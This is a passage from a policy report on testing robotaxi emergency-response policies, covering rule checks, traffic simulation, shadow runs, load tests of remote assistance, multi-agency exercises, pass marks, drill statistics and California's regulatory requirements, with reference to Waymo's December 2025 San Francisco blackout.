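| 10. Information | Tell riders their group, likely wait and other ways out; update after every change of mode | City and operator | Each message and when it arrived |
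| 11. Overrides | Duty manager only; written reason; expires after 30 minutes | State | Person, reason, area and effect |
| 12. Review | After every emergency, and whenever the fleet or service area grows by a quarter | City and state | Changes made and the evidence for them |

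## Testing the policy before it is needed

An operator can test a specification like this one in five ways. The cheapest is to check the rules on paper, and the most expensive is an exercise with fire engines on closed streets. The operator should start with the cheaper tests, because a contradiction in the rules that takes an hour to fix can spoil an exercise that took months to arrange. The worked examples and pass marks below are invented unless a source is cited.

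### Checking the rules for contradictions and gaps

A careful reader can find mistakes in the specimen specification without any software. Suppose a blackout has put the fleet in withdrawn mode, and then a fire breaks out. The evacuation order calls for evacuation mode, but the fleet can leave withdrawn mode only after half an hour of good readings, and then only for restricted mode. Software that followed these rules would keep every car parked while people were trying to get out. The duty manager and the emergency centre should be able to switch the fleet directly from withdrawn to evacuation mode, using whichever cars can still drive safely.

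A failing phone network causes a similar problem. The fleet withdraws once 10% of its cars are out of contact, which is most likely to happen during a disaster. In evacuation mode, the dispatcher should stop sending cars into places without coverage, unless a marshal with a radio is there, but lost contact should not automatically end the evacuation.

The hotline threshold is also wrong and should be 30 seconds. The fleet restricts service when first responders wait a minute for an answer, but California allows only 30 seconds, so the operator could break the law on every call without triggering the restriction.

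A program can search for such mistakes systematically. If the rules depend on 12 yes-or-no conditions, the program can check all 4,096 combinations and list those for which the rules give no instruction or incompatible instructions. It also has to try events in different orders, since the blackout causes trouble only if it comes before the fire.

This check can't show whether the rules are wise or the information they rely on is accurate. A fleet with consistent rules could still send vehicles towards a fire if its hazard map is an hour old.

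### Simulating the city

Two free programs cover most of what an operator needs to simulate. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), from the German Aerospace Center, models every vehicle's movement second by second, so it can show how one stalled robotaxi blocks a junction. MATSim (Multi-Agent Transport Simulation) models each person's trips over a whole day. It can handle a larger region but shows less detail at each junction.

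Both programs have default settings that suit ordinary traffic but give misleading results in an emergency. SUMO normally removes a vehicle that has been stuck in a jam for five minutes and puts it back further along its route. In a replay of the San Francisco blackout, this would clear the jams that the operator wants to study, so the operator should turn the setting off. MATSim normally repeats the same day many times while its simulated people learn better routes. Real evacuees get one attempt, so the simulated ones should choose routes using only what they could know at the time.

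Before trusting a model, the operator should check that it can reproduce a recorded emergency. A replay of the 20 December 2025 blackout should produce close to the 1,593 stops by 829 cars in Waymo's filing, with many cars still stuck between 6 and 8 p.m. But almost any model with enough adjustable settings can match one event. The operator should therefore tune the model on the blackout, then see whether it predicts the Presidio gridlock without further changes. A city can't easily make this check while the details of the December stops stay confidential.

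The next step is to vary demand, road closures, network loss and staffing together. The earlier blackout calculation shows why, with 800 cars that each meet a dark signal every ten minutes and staff who can clear ten requests a minute.

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks for help | Requests staff can clear per minute | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | almost none |
| 5% | 5 | almost none |
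| 10% | 10 | almost none |
| 10% | 5 | 300 |

The fleet copes if half the staff are missing or if the cars ask for help twice as often, but if both happen, 300 cars stop and each waits an hour for an answer. An operator that tested one fault at a time would conclude that the fleet was safe. Four levels of each of the four factors make 256 combinations, and a few dozen computers can run each one several times overnight.

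The operator should also simulate the fleet it plans to have. SFMTA writes that the blackout matters mainly as a warning about larger fleets and larger emergencies. In the earlier example where 400 of 800 cars are stuck, doubling the fleet would triple the number of stuck cars to 1,200, because the staff could still keep only 400 moving. SFMTA also lists hazards that an earthquake could add, including gas leaks that start fires and the loss of roads that emergency crews and evacuees need.

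Simulated evacuees usually follow the plan more closely than real ones, who go back for a dog, take two cars, leave before their zone's turn, or accept a neighbour's offer without cancelling their robotaxi. Suppose a quarter of riders have gone when their car arrives, and each wasted pickup takes 15 minutes. That adds an average of five minutes to each completed trip. The fleet then moves about 5% fewer people on a 90-minute cycle, but 20% fewer on a 20-minute cycle to a bus stop, so the plan that performs best in a simulation where everybody shows up may not be best in practice.

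The surveys of three California fires give a plausible range for how many people leave without a mandatory order. An operator should test the policy at both ends of that range, and then against a worse case. The operator can't simulate behaviour that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to hold exercises with real people.

### Running the live dispatcher without moving cars

A simulation may contain a simplified copy of the dispatcher, but a shadow run uses the same version of the software that controls the real fleet, running on separate computers. The operator gives it made-up requests and records the instructions it would have sent to the cars.

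This test can show that the software is too slow. If each round of matching normally takes one second but takes 40 when 50,000 people ask for a car, the dispatcher will assign cars based on where they were 40 seconds ago. It can also show that programmers misunderstood the policy, for instance by leaving surge pricing on in the streets around an emergency zone.

The operator can check for unfair treatment by submitting 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in something the policy tells the dispatcher to ignore, such as Premier membership. Since riders within a priority group draw lots, the member should come first in about 500 pairs. A fair lottery would produce a count outside 469 to 531 only about 5% of the time, and a count of 600 would almost certainly mean membership still affects the ranking. The same test works for boarding time and past use of the service.

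The operator can also use shadow runs to practise safely with false orders. It can mix genuine messages with forged ones and honest mistakes, such as an address with two digits swapped, without telling the staff on duty which is which. The staff pass if they close small zones immediately, call the agency back, lift the false closures, and don't empty the whole city on an unconfirmed message.

A shadow run can't show the jams that the dispatcher's decisions would cause, because the cars don't move. Connecting the run to the traffic simulation partly fixes this. The operator must also make sure that no test instruction can reach a real car, since sending 300 cars to imaginary riders would block streets.

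### Load-testing remote assistance and telephone lines

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made 31 hotline calls over about five hours on 20 December, or only about one every ten minutes. The calls averaged five minutes including time on hold, so they would have kept one person busy about half the time. A test that sent 31 calls to the hotline on a quiet day would probably have gone well.

The hotline failed while remote assistance was overloaded. A useful test therefore has to load both at once, with the same staff, computers and supervisors that would handle a real emergency. (Other people may also have been calling the hotline, since the city's figures cover only its own dispatchers.)

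The operator can estimate beforehand how many people the hotline needs. If calls arrive at random, at the December rate, and each takes five minutes, one person would leave 52% of callers waiting, two people 11%, and three people 2%. With ten times as many calls, the operator would need only about 11 people to keep that figure at 2%, because a larger team can handle peaks more easily. The load test then shows whether real calls take five minutes or run to fifteen because the staff can't find the car.

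To test remote assistance, the operator should increase the rate of requests until the queue starts to grow, hold that rate for an hour or two, and then measure how long the queue takes to clear. Recorded scenes with known right answers are best because they let the operator count mistakes as well as delays. Hurried staff may send a car into a junction that isn't clear. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented San Francisco's complaints to state regulators in *CPUC Status Conference* and noted that Waymo and its then competitor Cruise had both cited errors by remote staff in incidents they reviewed.

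In its testing rules, the California DMV asks companies for the average and maximum latency between a car and its remote assistant, which is the time a signal takes to travel. Latency doesn't include the wait for a person to look at the car's request, so a company could report a fifth of a second on an evening when each car waits 40 minutes.

The operator should run some of these tests without notice, at night or during a shift change, and with half the staff absent, as they might be if the disaster struck the city where they work. It needs extra staff on duty during the tests so that real cars don't wait behind test requests. A load test can't show how many requests the cars will send in a disaster, so the operator has to estimate that number from simulations and past emergencies.

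### Exercises with fire, police and transport agencies

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a standard method for exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Most American emergency agencies already know it, so an operator should use it instead of inventing its own. The organisers first agree on what to test, then list the events they will present to the players. Evaluators watch and rate each task on a four-step scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Afterwards the organisers write a report and an improvement plan that assigns every problem an owner and a deadline.

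HSEEP recommends starting with discussions and building up to exercises in the field. In a table-top exercise, the people who would run the response sit in one room and say what they would do as the news comes in. A first one for a robotaxi fleet might use these events:

| Simulated time | News | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | A third of the city's traffic lights go dark | Who restricts the fleet, and when does the city hear about it? |
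| 2:40 | Police close a district, and the fire department reserves its only exit | Who decides which way the cars leave? |
| 3:10 | An unknown caller orders every robotaxi off the streets | Who checks, and what do the cars do meanwhile? |
| 3:30 | A fire starts where the phone network has failed | How do people there ask for a car? |
| 4:00 | The state suspends the whole fleet over a software fault | Who carries the people that the robotaxis were going to carry? |

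The last question is the most important for the city, because its evacuation plan has to work without robotaxis. SFMTA's operations centre should take part too. In a disaster it chooses routes for emergency vehicles, helps people who can't leave by themselves, and takes city employees to work, so it would compete with the dispatcher for roads.

Table-top exercises are good at exposing confusion about who is in charge, but they often miss delays, such as a 53-minute wait on hold, because all the participants are in the same room.

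Philip Koopman's proposal after the blackout addresses this weakness. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that he wants the company to stage practice disasters at its own test sites, with city officials present. On a test track, the operator can switch off every traffic light, cut the cars' connection and send a fire engine through the jam without endangering anyone. A track can't hold 400 stuck cars, but if 30 real cars share the remote-assistance queue with requests from 370 simulated ones, the firefighters on the track will wait about as long as they would in the city.

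These drills should time each step a crew must go through. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car, ask it to move the car remotely, and finally get permission to drive it themselves. If a drill showed that the first three steps take six minutes and the last takes 40 seconds, crews should be able to go straight to the last.

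The test should also include an officer directing traffic. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that an officer in the middle of a junction can't safely walk over to discuss one car with a remote adviser. More than two years before the blackout, they listed signal outages among the situations where this matters.

Some of the volunteers who play evacuees should use wheelchairs, speak little English or have no smartphone. The organisers should let them behave as they like, but ask a few to refuse to get out, bring too much luggage or walk off. Events can also combine in ways that planners don't expect. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire while others were running out of charge and blocking traffic. A field exercise could place a burning car behind a line of stalled ones.

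### Training that already takes place

Waymo told California regulators at the 2023 hearing that it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. The sessions covered how to approach a car, disconnect its power, fight a fire in it and cut people out, with practice on real vehicles.

All of that is useful, but it prepares a crew for one car. Nicholson and colleagues complained that the training didn't address the problems crews were having at the time, and that separate courses for each company were a burden. They wanted emergency responders to evaluate the companies' improvements, and the companies to pay for it. This last request is the most valuable because an evaluation tests whether the car and the company do what firefighters need, rather than whether firefighters understand the car, as a course does.

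Separate training courses from each company are becoming more of a burden as new vehicles arrive. In September 2026, crews in Austin completed training on Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) calls the vehicle a new tactical challenge. Crews who have learnt to drive a stalled Waymo out of the way need a different method for a Cybercab, and in a blackout they might meet both in the same street. Cities should ask the companies for one joint course and one joint drill.

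### Measures and pass marks

The operator and the city should agree on pass marks before a test, since afterwards it's tempting to call whatever happened acceptable. These are proposals:

| Measure | Pass mark | Loophole to close |
|---|---|---|
| People moved from the danger area | At least 90% of the number the operator promised the city | The operator could promise too little, so the city should make its own estimate |
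| Longest wait, by district and priority group | Nobody in the first group misses a deadline; nobody else waits over 30 minutes longer than the app told them | Keep counting the wait after a cancellation until the rider has other help |
| Time to clear a geofence | Instruction within two minutes, last car out within ten | Test at rush hour with cars already inside |
| Obstruction of emergency crews | No block over five minutes, and at most one minute of delay per hour overall | Also report how many people got no ride, so that parking the fleet doesn't count as success |
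| Cars needing retrieval | Under 1% of those on the road | Count any car that blocks a lane for over 15 minutes, even if it later drives off |

Waymo would have failed the last three on 20 December. A car was still blocking Grant Avenue 21 minutes after the city's first message to avoid the fire there, and the ambulance delay was eight times the proposed limit. There were at least 63 retrievals, or about 7.6% of the cars if none needed help twice.

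California's new quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles won't provide the last measure. The DMV counts a stop in a traffic lane only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. That definition would leave out over 96% of the December stops, however long they lasted.

An operator should also compare results between groups of riders. If disabled people wait noticeably longer than others in the same district and priority group, the policy has a fault, even if every wait is within the limit.

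### What thirty successful drills can prove

Suppose the fleet clears a geofence in time in all 30 drills. If the chance of failure in each drill is p, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, 30 perfect drills rule out only failure rates above about 10%. A city with two large emergencies a year could still see a failure every five years on average.

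| Drills in a row without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 drills, dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%, and the operator would then need 46 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it below 10%. The operator should fix the number of drills beforehand, because a company that keeps running them until the results look good may get those results by luck.

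The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent, which is often wrong for a robotaxi fleet. The cars all run the same software and receive the same message, so one fault can affect every car, like the one that stopped Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. For that kind of fault, a drill in which 300 cars obey a geofence counts as one success, not 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 95% rather than just under 1%. Thirty drills on the same sunny afternoon have a similar weakness because they all test the same conditions.

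No operator will hold 300 field exercises, but an operator can learn more from each one by recording times instead of just passes and failures. If the limit is ten minutes, thirty drills that all take between three and five minutes are much better evidence than thirty that take between eight and ten. The operator can also use its simulation to predict the result of each drill beforehand. If the predictions are usually close, the operator has some reason to trust the thousands of simulated runs that cover rarer situations. If they aren't, it should fix the simulation before relying on its results.

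### Software that has changed since the last test

A fleet's software may change every few weeks, and strictly speaking, a successful drill counts only for the version it tested. The operator can't repeat every test after every update, so it has to decide which earlier results a change could affect.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Priority rules, fares or dispatch software | Rule check, recorded emergencies and shadow run, before release |
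| Driving software | Track tests with dark signals, hand signals and no connection |
| Remote-assistance software, staffing or shifts | Load test |
| Fleet or service area, by a quarter or more | Simulation, load test and table-top exercise |
| Vehicle model | Responder training and field drill |
| An agency's contact details | Test message and call-back |

The tests in the first row take little effort because computers can run them overnight. Even if nothing on the list has changed, the operator should repeat all the tests once a year, because staff leave and cities rebuild their roads.

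New software should go to a tenth of the fleet first, so that an unknown fault can't stop every car. When a hurricane is two days away, the operator should release only updates that fix a known danger, and should keep the last fully tested version ready to reinstall.

California's permit rules don't require this kind of retesting. Under the DMV's deployment rules, a company needs approval before it adds a type of road, area or vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not before it changes the dispatcher. A company could rewrite the rules for who gets a car in an evacuation, or halve its remote-assistance staff, without applying again.

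### What California requires

The main requirement is a safety case, which the DMV defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence" that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must cover remote assistance, among other subjects, and the company must describe how it tests its incident response plans. The rules list simulations, dry runs and table-top exercises as examples but don't require any of them. They also don't require the city to take part.

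Companies submit only a description of the safety case because the DMV considered the full evidence too technical and voluminous. The department's Final Statement of Reasons adds that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so each company explains which standards it followed. This flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it makes companies' claims hard to compare. The department may consult outside experts, and could usefully ask them how a fleet would behave in a blackout.

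A company must also drive 50,000 test miles in each phase before it can apply to deploy. Waymo's California fleet covered that distance about every three and a quarter hours last summer. Those miles show how individual cars drive, and a company could complete them without a hundred cars ever needing help at once.

Each company also has to update its first-responder plan every year, according to the California DMV announcement. The plan explains how to contact the company, approach a car, move it and put out a fire in it. Like the training, it deals mostly with one vehicle at a time.

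The emergency plans SFMTA has asked regulators to require would go further, because companies would have to test them with public agencies in table-top exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. Small fleets should face lighter demands, since a company with ten cars can't block a city's traffic and may be unable to afford a full-scale exercise.

Some work has begun without a mandate. SFCTA and its counterpart in Contra Costa County are using a federal road-safety grant to develop communication protocols, tools and plans for major emergencies, and San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to join the effort. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo promised after the blackout to improve its emergency protocols and update its training for first responders. The grant should also pay for a drill that measures how the fleet performs, because neither the protocols nor Waymo's promise can show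 that.

### Who should see the results

Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing exactly how an operator checks an order would help people forge one, and staffing figures may help a competitor. A company may also look less hard for faults if every fault it finds is reported in the news.

A city can't plan around test results it hasn't seen. If a load test shows that remote assistance fails when 200 cars need help at once, the fire department needs to know that before the next blackout. Residents need to know how many people the fleet can move, so they don't wait for a car that won't come.

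The operator should be free to run exploratory tests in private, as long as it tells the state and the affected city within, say, three days about any fault that could block emergency crews or strand riders. Once a year it should also take a standard test that the state and the city design, with evaluators who don't work for the company. The agencies should receive the full results, and the public should get the pass marks, the scores and the list of unfixed problems, without details that would help a forger. Each result should include the date, the number of cars and the software version, so that anyone can see whether it still applies to the current fleet.
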